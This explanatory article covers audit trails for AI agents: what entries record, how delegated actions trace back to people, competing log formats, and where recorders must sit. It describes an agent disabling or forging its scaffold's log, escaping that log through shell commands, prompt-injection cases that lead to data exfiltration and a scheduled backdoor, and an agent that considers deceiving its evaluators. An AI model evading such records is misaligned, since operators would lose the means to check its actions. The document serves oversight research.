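# Audit trails of AI systems and agents: what logs of their actions can show, and why a neural network's computation is hard to log

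## What is an audit trail of an AI system?

An audit trail of an AI system is a lasting, ordered record of what the system did, which one party keeps so that another can later check what happened. Each entry in it describes one event, such as a request to a language model, a command that ran on a computer, or a person's approval of a payment. The recorder is the component that observes the events and writes the entries.

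Much of the recent work on such records concerns agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where its outputs trigger actions and the results become new input. A chatbot's mistake is usually visible in its answer. But an agent can work for hours and take thousands of steps, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) argues that failures in such runs are mostly sequences of actions. One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that deletes a production database, the live one that holds customers' data. Afterwards people want to know which command ran, which automatic check let it through and whether a human approved it, and they can't learn this from the empty database.

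### One small task, step by step

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a small job through Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The model itself never touches the file. Around it sits a scaffold, which is ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. (Bolin, like many engineers, calls this the harness.) The job then goes as follows:

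1. The scaffold assembles a list: general instructions, the available tools, the folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, last, the user's sentence. It sends the list to the model's server.
2. The server turns the list into tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text. The model produces new tokens in reply, and the server turns them back into text.
3. The reply contains some reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request for the scaffold to do something. Here the request is to run the command that prints the README. It carries an identifier.
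4. The scaffold runs the command on the user's machine and adds the output to the list under the same identifier.
5. The scaffold sends the whole list again, now longer, and the model replies again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls. It stops when a reply contains no tool call, only a message to the user that the diagram is in place.

The transcript is the full record of one run, containing its instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results. The scaffold keeps a history of the run to supply the model's input, but this history may not preserve the whole transcript. When it approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter one, part of which is an encrypted item that the user's side cannot read. Keeping the original requires copying it before it is replaced. The reasoning in step 3 also reaches the scaffold as a short summary plus an encrypted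 block, and the server controls one of the instructions at the start of the input. So the user's computer holds most of what the model saw and wrote, and OpenAI's server handles the rest. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in agent tests, where the test, the scaffold and the model's provider each contribute part of the input, and it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

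The agent's closing message may also be wrong, because it is model output too. If the agent writes "I added a diagram", the evidence that the diagram exists is the changed file and the command that changed it.

An observer can record these events at the interface boundaries, where parts of the system affect each other only through messages of a defined kind. One boundary lies between the scaffold and the model's server, and only lists and replies cross it. Another lies between the scaffold and the command line, where commands go one way and output comes back. A recorder at either boundary can copy every message without any knowledge of what happens on the far side. If the agent had booked a flight instead of editing a file, the airline's website would be a further boundary, and the airline could keep its own record. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents*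 that each party can see different things. The deployer, who operates the agent and serves it to users, generally has access to all its outputs. The airline sees only the requests it receives, but it knows more about what they led to.

### Levels of record, from outside to inside

A single moment in the README job leaves traces at several levels. The outermost are events in the operating system, the software that starts programs and opens files for them. The innermost are activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes one input. The levels in between include tool calls, model calls and the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

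| Level | In the README job | What a record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system events | A process starts and opens the file. | It shows what happened on the machine, including effects that no tool call mentions. |
| Tool calls | The scaffold receives the request to print the file and returns the text. | It shows which actions the model requested through the scaffold and what came back. |
| Model calls | The list goes to the server and a reply returns. | It shows what information the model had when it produced each output. |
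| Written reasoning | The model writes some text before the tool call. | It shows what the model wrote about the task, which may or may not be why it acted. |
| Activations | The network computes large sets of numbers for every token. | It shows the computation itself, in a form that people cannot read directly. |

No level replaces the others. *AgentSight* (2025) describes the problem at the outer levels as a gap between intent and action. Tools that follow the agent's own software record its prompts and tool calls but miss anything that happens in processes outside it. Security tools that watch the operating system record all the low-level activity but can't distinguish a harmless job from a malicious one, because deleting a file looks the same in both. Suppose an agent writes a script in the morning and the computer's scheduler runs it at night. The tool-call record shows the agent writing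 the script and the operating-system record shows the script running, but someone still has to connect the two.

In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make that connection automatically. Their tool reads the traffic between agent and model, labels each exchange, and stores the label in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The label then passes to the processes, files and network connections that descend from the exchange. In their case studies, they used the labels to trace attacks that persisted across unrelated processes back to the exchange with the model where each began. The labels establish which exchange set off an action, but not why the model produced that output. Chan and colleagues treat that as a separate matter. They use "visibility" for information about who uses agents, and where, why and how, and "explainability" for understanding why a system generated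 a particular output.

### Debugging, monitoring and auditing

Engineers who build agents already keep records of model calls and tool calls, and an audit trail may well contain the same events. It differs from those records in who reads it and what that reader has to take on trust, rather than in how long it is stored.

A debugging log serves the people who run the system. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, for instance, define a standard record for each call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool call, so that different monitoring products can use it. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that tools of this kind assume a cooperative operator, meaning that one party writes the log, reads it, and can change it. This assumption is reasonable for debugging, because an engineer who falsifies her own log mainly misleads herself.

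Monitoring software inspects an agent's activity as it happens and can raise an alarm or block an action. It doesn't have to store anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging service that immediately deletes an abusive message without storing the conversation. Some customers insist on monitoring without storage because they don't want a provider to keep their confidential inputs. But a monitor only catches what can be recognised at that moment, so it suits clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools. Detecting a pattern that only becomes visible after months, or across many agents, requires a record.

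An audit trail has to be credible to a reader who does not trust the operator, such as a customer, a regulator or another company whose agent handed over the task. In the deleted database example, the operator's engineers look up the failing call in their log and fix the scaffold. If there had been a monitor, it might have stopped the command. The customer wants to know whether a human approved the deletion, and has little reason to accept a file that the operator could have edited. The trail therefore has to be tamper-evident, which means that a reader can detect later changes to it, even though nothing prevents them.

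Existing practice seems to fall well short of this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, calls protection against later modification the least developed attribute in the work it reviews. The published descriptions of the tracing systems it compares report no tamper-evidence or signing. The systems may still have such protection, but without it a trace is only as trustworthy as the party holding it. A reader also needs the trace to be complete, meaning that every relevant action produced an entry, and protecting existing entries doesn't ensure this. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder guarantees that the events it received stay unaltered, but not that it received every event.

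*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three terms that are often used loosely. Auditing is reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence. Auditability is the property of a system that makes this possible. Accountability is the ability to determine whether the system complied with the rules and to assign responsibility. An organisation that promises accountability in a policy document still has to build auditability into its software before an incident happens. Much of this work has to be done in the scaffold, where, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), audit evidence "is produced or lost".

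### Where the idea comes from

The concern about whether a log can be trusted came from computer security. A server's log is of little use after a break-in if the intruder could have edited it unnoticed, so Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed logs whose entries are cryptographically linked, so that any change to an old entry can be detected. Their design protects entries written before an intruder takes control of the machine, but the intruder can then write false new ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for agents.

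An aircraft's flight recorder, or black box, keeps time-stamped data in a rugged unit and overwrites the oldest data as it records. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's as little as 30 seconds. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot have a similar device. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant internal status data, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes such a recorder for Pepper, a humanoid robot. It would store the motor commands, sampled joint positions, the robot's location and the high-level decisions of its AI. For spoken commands, it would ideally store both the raw sound and the speech recogniser's text, so that an investigator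 could tell whether the robot misheard an order or carried it out badly. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, drafts an open standard for such a recorder, as a device or a software module.

The analogy with aircraft is imperfect, because a crash is obvious at once and the last day of data usually covers the cause. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that finds and hires staff for a company over a long period. Any bias may show only across many decisions, long after a recorder that overwrites old data has lost the early ones, and perhaps after the agent has stopped running. The activity logs they describe would hold selected inputs and outputs of an agent, including its exchanges with tools and other agents, and possibly changes to the agent itself, such as updates to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They also discuss real-time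 monitoring and identifiers that mark an agent's outputs as its own. They present all three measures as options and do not call for immediate adoption. Their main reservation is privacy, since a detailed log of an agent that acts for a person in most things would record nearly everything that person does.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an audit trail that records how a system came to be in use, rather than what it did. It is a chronological, tamper-evident ledger of training, evaluation, release and later changes, and it gives human decisions the same standing as technical events. They imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to establish which version of the model was live, which instructions and settings applied, and who had approved them.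 In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. The ledger would put it in one sequence, but it would not contain the reason for the bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail can verify the order of events without showing that one caused another. Someone investigating an agent's misstep will often need both the history of the system and the record of its actions, since a tool call that is proper under one approved configuration can be a violation under another.

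The aim now has fairly broad backing. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities for AI safety that came out of a meeting in Singapore that May. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include AI companies, government institutes and universities. Its companion report on agents lists auditability as one of ten principles, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after the run. The report advises developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected.

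Specialists disagree about whether an audit trail should include a model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out and record only the action that the model proposed. They argue that reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Kirgis and colleagues consider it especially important, because intentions often appear there before any outward action reflects them. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considered it. They disagree partly because they have different readers in mind. Parties to a dispute need stable evidence of what an agent did, while a safety tester is looking for early signs of what it might do. The operator of an agent like Codex may be unable to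 log the full reasoning in readable form anyway, since it arrives as a summary and an encrypted block.

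## What does an entry record, and how are entries linked?

Suppose a company keeps its customers' real orders in a production database and uses a second copy, staging, for tests. Mara, an engineer, asks an agent to clear leftover test data out of staging. The agent proposes deleting a table called "orders", an automatic check requires Mara's approval, and she approves. The table then disappears from production. A good entry would let a later reader work out how that happened.

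### One deletion, field by field

| Field | In this case | What a reader cannot settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The maintenance agent, version 2.1, in run 7 | Which of the company's agents deleted the table |
| For whom | Mara, who asked for a clean-up of staging | Whose request the agent was carrying out |
| Permission | A login that works on both databases, for a task that covers only staging | Whether the agent broke a limit or nobody had set one |
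| Proposed call | Delete "orders", with no mention of a database | What the model asked for |
| Policy decision | The rule on destructive commands, version 3: ask a human | Whether any check looked at the call, and under which rules |
| Human approval | Mara, at 14:02, and the text on her screen: "Delete table orders?" | Whether a person agreed, and to what |
| Executed command | Delete "orders" on production | What ran, and where |
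| Effect | The table and its 40,000 rows are gone | What the command changed |
| What the model had seen | Mara's request and a list of tables | Whether the model had the information to avoid the mistake |
| Software versions | Fingerprints of the agent's code and of its tools | Which code turned the proposal into the command |

The Agent Flight Recorder, the prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, arranges similar information in eight fields. Six match rows of the table: intent (the proposed call), policy evaluation, human approval, execution, effects and code provenance. Context provenance lists the documents and earlier tool outputs that went into the step, with a hash of each, and names the environment where the action ran. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Anyone who still has a document can recompute its hash to check that it is the same document, but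 the hash alone doesn't reveal the text. The last field, delegation provenance, identifies the agent that handed over the task, the entry that records the handover, and the authority the agent passed on.

None of the eight fields is for the person who made the original request, so Mara's name would appear in the entry only because she also approved the deletion.

The word "intent" has two meanings in this literature. In the Flight Recorder, it means the tool name and arguments that the model proposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the reasoning behind the proposal, for reasons such as privacy and providers' contracts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "invocation intent" for the task or instruction that ties an action to a purpose a human approved. An auditor checking whether an action served its purpose needs the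 human's instruction, which a field with only the model's proposal doesn't contain.

The approval field also has to record more than the fact that someone approved. Mara's screen showed the name of a table but no database, so recording only "approved by Mara" would make her responsible for something she never saw. The Flight Recorder keeps the approver's identity, the prompt and the time. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that a production system should bind the approver to the specific action with a cryptographic signature. Surapani and colleagues point out that although a signature proves that the holder of a key approved something, cryptography cannot prove that the person understood and intended what followed.

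### The proposed call and the executed command

In the case of Mara's lost table, the model's call named the table but no database. The tool wrapper, the part of the scaffold that turns a call into a command, took the missing name from a settings file that pointed to production. A trail with only the proposed call would not mention production, while one with only the executed command would make it seem that the model had chosen it. An investigator needs both to see that they differ, and can then use the software versions to find the faulty wrapper.

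Refused calls are another reason to keep separate fields for the proposal and the execution, since a refused call has only a proposal. Policy software may also change a call before it runs. Surapani and colleagues want an independent control that can deny or transform each call at this stage. With such a control, the command that runs may legitimately differ from the one the model wrote.

It also matters when the recorder writes the entry. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, proposes a common log format. Its first version, from March 2026, allowed an operator to write every entry after the event. Such a log could state that a check had allowed a deletion, but it would not be evidence that the check came before the deletion.

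The August revision, version 01, adds a mandatory field for whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. It also requires two entries, one for the authorisation and one for the outcome, when a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk takes an action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or hands work to another agent. But the recorder fills in the timing field itself, so a reader who distrusts the recorder gains little from it. Sharif counts a false value as a breach of the format, but to detect one, the reader would need outside evidence, such as a timestamp from an independent authority, which the format allows but does not require.

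### Sessions, pointers and parallel calls

A long run can produce thousands of entries, so a reader needs a way to find related ones. The simplest link is a session identifier that all entries from one run share. Without it, the entries of two agents working at the same time are mixed together in one list. Within a session, a call identifier ties each result to the call that produced it.

Formats also give entries a pointer to a "parent", but they define the word differently. In Sharif's draft, an entry's parent is the previous entry in the session, so the pointer gives the order of entries. In the Flight Recorder, the parent event in the delegation field is the entry in which another agent asked for the work, so a reader can trace an action back to the request behind it.

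The order of entries can mislead when an agent sends several calls at once. Suppose Mara's agent starts a backup and the deletion together, and the backup finishes a moment earlier. The trail lists the backup as entry 41 and the deletion as entry 42, and a reader may well conclude, wrongly, that the agent waited for the backup to finish before deleting anything. The Flight Recorder sends all entries through a single writer, which numbers them as they arrive and can tag those that ran as a group. With the tag, a reader knows that the numbers show the order in which entries arrived, not whether one action led to the next. The tag is optional, and without it entries 41 and 42 look like any other pair. Sharif avoids the problem by forbidding branches within a session, so an agent that splits into parallel paths has to open a separate session for each.

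Clock times can't replace these links when several agents take part, because each agent has its own clock. Sharif requires an alert when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds, and suggests using delegation entries to line up the logs of different agents. This works because an agent can't start a delegated task before the other agent delegates it.

### Tracing a delegated action back to a person

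Now suppose that Mara speaks to agent A, which plans the clean-up and hands the deletion to agent B. Each agent has its own log, and together they contain six entries:

1. **A-1:** Mara asks A to remove leftover test data from staging.
2. **A-2:** A reads the list of tables.
3. **A-3:** A delegates to B the deletion of "orders", with authority over staging only.
4. **B-1:** B's session opens. The entry contains A's identity, a pointer to A-3 and the limit "staging only".
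5. **B-2:** B proposes the deletion, and a policy check allows it.
6. **B-3:** The command runs on production. The entry points to B-2.

An investigator works backwards from the damage. B-3 leads to the authorisation in B-2, which belongs to the session that opened with B-1. B-1 points to A-3 in the other log, and A's session begins with Mara's request. The limits recorded in these entries show where things went wrong. A-3 restricted B to staging and the command ran on production, so the breach happened on B's side. If A-3 had granted authority over any database, A would have passed on more authority than Mara gave it, and B would have stayed within its orders. If the entries didn't record the limits, the trail would lead back to Mara in both cases and the investigator couldn't tell them apart.

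When the two agents belong to different companies, it also matters which log contains the link. The Flight Recorder puts the pointer in B's log, so someone who holds only that log knows which entry to request from A's operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend including a signed token with the pointer that states the scope of authority, so that a third party can confirm that A granted it. Sharif's draft puts the link in A's log instead. A's delegation entry names B, but the first entry of any session must leave its parent field empty, so an investigator with only B's log could trace events back only to B-1. Sharif requires a delegation entry for a parallel path to refer to the new session, but the draft's list of delegation fields has no field for that reference.

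These chains often break in practice. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls in which every login is valid but nobody can connect the call to a task that a person authorised. In one of their examples, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo. An agent passes the booking to a sub-agent, which charges $847 to the user's card under a limit of $1,500. The payment service can check the sub-agent's identity, and perhaps the amount, but the sub-agent's access token does not carry the chain from the user. They found no standard mechanism for passing this chain along in the work they reviewed. They also cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, though they caution that the figure may not be representative.

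### The formats in use

Sharif's draft is the most explicit attempt at an audit format, but it is one person's proposal. The IETF lists its first version as an individual draft and assigns it to no standards stream. The format requires each entry to identify the agent, its version and the session, and to give the type of action and its outcome. To protect privacy, it bans raw inputs and outputs from entries, which instead hold hashes of the parameters, the responses and, optionally, the reasoning. An operator who wants the originals has to store them in a separate system.

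The draft's own example shows what this leaves out. Six entries describe a payment of £500: the session opens, the agent calls a sanctions check, the result comes back clear, a policy approves the payment, the transfer succeeds and the session closes. The entries show which version of the policy applied and that the transfer took 890 milliseconds, but not who received the money, because the recipient is hidden in a hash. The amount is visible only because the example puts it in a field meant for the estimated cost of an action. No human appears in the entries either. The format has a field for a person who intervenes, but none for the person the agent acts for.

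OpenTelemetry's conventions, which are designed for debugging, leave out different things. Their unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. The span for a tool call must state the kind of operation and, after a failure, the type of error. OpenTelemetry recommends adding the tool's name and the call identifier. Arguments and results may be sensitive, so they are recorded only if the developer turns them on. With the default settings, the span for Mara's deletion might therefore show that a database tool ran without an error, but not which table it deleted or where. Even with everything turned on, the span has only one attribute for arguments, so it cannot hold both the proposed call and the executed command, and it has no attribute for a policy decision or an approval. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* put the agent's name and version and the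 conversation identifier in a wider span that covers the agent's whole run. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions were still under development in August 2026 and had no official release, so they may change.

PROV, a 2013 Recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is older and more general than the other formats. It describes how things came about in terms of entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or programs responsible for an activity). In Mara's case, the deletion is an activity that *used* the list of tables and *was associated with* B. B *acted on behalf of* A, and A *acted on behalf of* Mara. Surapani and colleagues note that following the *acted on behalf of* links recovers the whole delegation chain. PROV thus has a built-in way to record the person behind the request, which the other formats lack. But it has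 no set form for a tool call and no terms of its own for a policy decision or an approval. A task with dozens of calls, several sub-agents and thousands of retrieved documents also produces a large graph that takes a lot of computation to search.

Developers have extended PROV many times, for example to cover human decisions in scientific workflows or the training of models. *PROV-AGENT (2025)* extends it to AI agents that steer such workflows, on the grounds that earlier extensions for software agents predate these AI agents and lack the necessary concepts. *From Agent Traces to Trust* sorts the relations that an agent's trail needs by how well PROV covers them. PROV already has "use", "generate" and "derive", has weaker versions of others such as "depend on" and "trigger", and has no direct equivalent of "support" or "contradict". Suppose B reads in a document that "orders" contains live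 customer data, and then reports that the table is safe to delete. PROV can record that B used the document, but someone has to compare what the two texts mean to record that the document contradicts the report.

Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, describes a smaller proposal, another individual IETF draft, which packs a session's log and a program to check it into a single file. The log keeps inputs and outputs in readable form, except for passwords and similar secrets, and has no fields for policy decisions, approvals or delegation. The integrity check doesn't cover the inputs and outputs, although Stone lists a change to any field as detectable.

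| Format | Status | How it links entries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | Individual IETF draft, version 01, August 2026 | Session identifier, previous entry, delegation entry | The person behind the request; readable arguments, results and reasoning |
| OpenTelemetry | In development, no release by late August 2026 | Conversation identifier, enclosing span | Policy decisions, approvals and authority; by default, arguments and results |
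| W3C PROV | W3C Recommendation, 2013 | Relations such as "used" and "acted on behalf of" | A set form for tool calls, policy decisions and approvals; whether evidence supports a claim |
| AIVS (Stone) | Individual IETF draft, March 2026 | Session identifier, previous entry | Policy decisions, approvals and delegation |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Research prototype, 2026 | Previous entry, delegating entry, optional tag for parallel calls | The person behind the request; the model's reasoning |

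### Do separate fields help an investigator?

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on synthetic logs with planted failures. They compared lookups in the Flight Recorder's fields with text searches in a plain log, and measured precision, the share of returned entries that answer the question. In one scenario, a malicious instruction in a document led to a destructive action, and the task was to find the guardrail check on that action. A text search for general terms for such checks returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, a precision of 0.013. A lookup by the name of the rule returned only the correct entry, a precision of 1.0.

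They also asked whether another agent had delegated the destructive action. The text search returned all 13 delegation entries in the log, only one of which was correct, for a precision of 0.077. The Flight Recorder followed the pointer and again scored 1.0. The gap was smaller in a scenario much like Mara's, where an agent acted on production by mistake. A text search for "staging" returned two entries, one of them correct, and the field lookup returned only the correct one.

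We can conclude little about real investigations from these numbers, because the scenarios were artificial, each query ran on a single generated log, and the researchers wrote the queries themselves for failures they had planted. They acknowledge this and add that their baseline was a plain log, not a mature audit product. The guardrail comparison also seems to favor the Flight Recorder, since the text search used broad terms while the lookup used the exact name of the rule. Searching the plain log for that name might have worked far better, if the log contained it. The result for rebuilding the whole chain from the malicious document to the harmful action seems more reliable. The text search scored zero on that task because the plain log had no pointers between entries, and better search terms could not have recovered the missing links.

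## Where must the recorder sit to see every action?

Well-chosen fields don't help an investigator if the log has no entry for the harmful action. Whether it has one depends largely on where the recorder sits, and computer security has had a principle for choosing that location since the 1970s.

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and feared that one of them would write a program to get at files above their clearance. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed sending every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs through a single mechanism, which would check it against a list of permitted references. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, invoked every time, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A commercial operating system that Anderson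 examined failed these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program called on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to examine.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the name "complete mediation" to the rule that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. The rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify who made each request.

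Likewise, a recorder captures every action only if no action can reach its target without passing the point where the recorder sits. Legitimate users soon complain when a lock wrongly refuses them, but nobody notices when a recorder fails to write an entry. An operator can make such failures visible by holding each action until its entry is written, so that a broken recorder stops the work, but this isn't possible with a recorder that only observes actions.

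### Five positions, one deletion

Suppose this time Mara's agent writes a short script that deletes the "orders" table, instead of calling the database tool. It runs the script with a shell command, a line of text that tells the computer to run a program. A recorder could sit in any of five places.

A recorder inside the scaffold logs Mara's request, the model's replies, the command that started the script and whatever the script printed. It probably logs the script's text too, if the agent wrote the file through a tool call. It doesn't log what the script did while it ran. *AgentSight* points out that an agent can escape such a recorder with a single shell command, and that the recorder needs constant updates as agent software changes. The recorder is also part of the system it is supposed to check, so a compromised agent may be able to disable it or add false entries.

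A **gateway** is a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools and forwards each request. It can record the tool, the arguments and the login, and it keeps working if the scaffold's own log fails. Here it records nothing, because the script connects to the database directly. For the gateway's record to be complete, the operator has to close every other route, for instance by keeping the database password in the gateway and blocking direct connections. Surapani and colleagues, who compare positions for permission checks, note that a check at the gateway may still lack information about the task behind a call and whether an untrusted document influenced it. A recorder there would lack the same information.

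A program must make a system call to the operating-system kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. A recorder in the kernel can log these calls whether or not the scaffold declared the action as a tool call. It would show the script starting and connecting to the database server, but not what Mara asked for or, if the connection is encrypted, the deletion command. It also records only its own machine, and the table is deleted on another.

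A recorder on the network can log which machine connected to which address, when, and how much data passed. Encryption usually hides the rest. The recorder also misses any action that stays on the agent's machine, such as deleting a local file. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever attacker can undo records of tampering that a computer stores internally. The advantage of a network recorder is that it is a separate device, so someone who takes over the agent's machine does not automatically control it.

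**At the service.** The database can log the deletion whether it came from a tool call, a gateway or a script. This position comes closest to complete mediation for actions on this database, but the log covers nothing else. It also often records only whose login was used, which leaves the attribution gap that Surapani and colleagues describe. Services may also leave out text on purpose. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft 365's audit log records only metadata about Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and omits prompts and responses for privacy and security reasons.

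Surapani and colleagues find that permission checks closer to the resource generally have more power to enforce but less context than checks closer to the model. They recommend checks at several levels. Recording at several levels would also help, because each log can reveal gaps in the others. If the database log contains a deletion and the scaffold's trail contains nothing that could have caused it, the trail is incomplete. To compare the logs, though, an investigator has to work out which entries belong to the same action.

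### How AgentSight matches model traffic to system events

That is hard because of the gap between intent and action that *AgentSight* describes. One of the paper's examples is the instruction "find and fix the bug in the authentication module". A kernel log might show only opened files, a compiler run and a test run, with nothing to indicate that they served one purpose or that anyone had asked for them.

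AgentSight, the tool that the paper describes, collects both sides from outside the agent's own code. It uses eBPF, a facility that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel itself. It works as follows:

1. **Read the model traffic.** The agent encrypts its messages to the model's server, so copying them from the network would yield nothing readable. AgentSight attaches a probe to the encryption library, the shared code that programs call to encrypt and decrypt. There it copies each request just before encryption and each reply just after decryption, and reassembles replies that arrive in fragments.
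2. **Record the system events.** Other probes log new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants, since a busy machine produces far too many others.
3. **Match by ancestry.** A process that starts another is its parent, so AgentSight can build a family tree and trace a compiler or a script back to the agent.
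4. **Match by timing.** It associates a reply with events that occur shortly afterwards, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
5. **Match by arguments.** It looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the reply in the system calls that follow.
6. **Interpret the result.** A second language model receives the combined log with instructions to act as a security analyst, and returns an assessment with a confidence score.

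If a reply includes a request for a script called clean.py, and a child process of the agent opens a file of that name 200 milliseconds later, all three signals agree and the link is fairly reliable. The signals can also disagree, because a script may compute the names of its target files as it runs, so they never appear in any reply, and an agent running several jobs may produce unrelated events within the same half second.

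The paper reports three case studies. In the first, an agent was asked to download and build a program, and a hidden instruction on a web page led it to send a file of user-account details to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged a likely attack because the actions did not fit the stated task. In the second case, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. The third followed six programming agents working on one project. The merged log contained 3,153 events and showed agents waiting for one another and retrying because they needed the same locked files.

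These cases show that joined records can be useful, but not how often AgentSight links records correctly, because the researchers did not compare its links with a known set of true ones. They argue from the design that no system action goes unobserved. The filter in step 2 limits that claim, because an action outside the agent's family tree never reaches the matching stage. The second model's verdict is only an interpretation, based partly on text that an attacker may have written.

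### A job that runs after the agent has exited

Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe to handle a case that AgentSight's matching can't. An attacker gets an agent to write a script and add it to the computer's scheduler, the program that starts jobs at set times. The agent exits, and an hour later the scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection that gives the attacker control of the machine.

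Ancestry cannot link the script to the agent, because the scheduler starts the script and is not a descendant of the agent. Matching by time also fails, because the script runs an hour after the model's reply, and a window that long would link the reply to everything the agent's machine did in that hour. The file name might still match, but Bao and colleagues argue that similar text can only suggest that two events concern the same file. Another program could have replaced the script in the meantime and kept its name.

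Some older security systems pass labels between processes and files in the kernel, so they can trace the connection back to the agent's process. But they cannot read the encrypted conversation, and they treat the agent's whole session as a single point.

AgentLoupe also reads model traffic at the encryption library, but the labels it keeps in the kernel make later matching unnecessary. Each new, independent request to the model gets a fresh number as its label. Say the number is 12. In the scheduled-job case:

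1. The agent's process carries label 12 and writes the script and the scheduler's instruction. The kernel keeps an internal record for every file, and AgentLoupe associates 12 with the records of both.
2. The agent exits, but the two files and their labels remain.
3. An hour later the scheduler opens its instruction and starts a new process, which opens and runs the script. The label passes from the files to the processes that use them.
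4. The process opens a network connection. AgentLoupe labels the socket, the kernel's endpoint for that connection, with 12 as well.

An investigator who starts from the suspicious connection can look up the number 12 and find the conversation. The experiment produced 165 raw log entries across five exchanges with the model, all in one chain with one number. The number alone therefore seems to lead to all five exchanges, and the investigator can then read the replies to see which one produced the script.

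In the second case study, which involved no scheduler, an agent in one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that agents read when they start. An agent in a later session obeyed it after an ordinary request from its user. AgentLoupe gives each new request its own number. If an earlier request influences a new one through a labelled file, AgentLoupe also records a pointer from the new request to the earlier one. This pointer connected the two sessions without merging them into one conversation, as a single label would have done.

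Labels can spread until nearly everything on the machine carries one, and they can also fail to pass where they should. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often either happens. Their evidence for tracing is these two cases, both of which they constructed. They leave a side-by-side comparison with other tools on such cases to future work, so their claim that AgentSight would miss the scheduled job appears to rest on AgentSight's design, though that design makes the claim convincing. Both tools slow an agent by only a few per cent on average.

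AgentLoupe also has practical gaps. It finds conversations by looking for text patterns typical of OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats, and its probe has to be attached to the encryption library the agent uses. The labels are in one kernel's memory, so they would presumably not survive a restart, and they would not follow Mara's script to the database server, where the table disappears.

### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

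A log kept by the service that holds the data should be the hardest to avoid, but Microsoft's experience with Copilot shows that even this log can miss actions. Copilot can find and summarise a company's files for an employee, and the audit log is supposed to show which files it read. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that the log sometimes omitted them. His article for Pistachio that August, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, explains that an ordinary request, worded in a certain way, could get Copilot to summarise a file without the access appearing in the log. Korman came across the gap while testing a product that relied on the log, so other users had probably triggered it by accident too.

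Korman describes the log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name. Either way, an investigator can't tell from the log who read a particular file.

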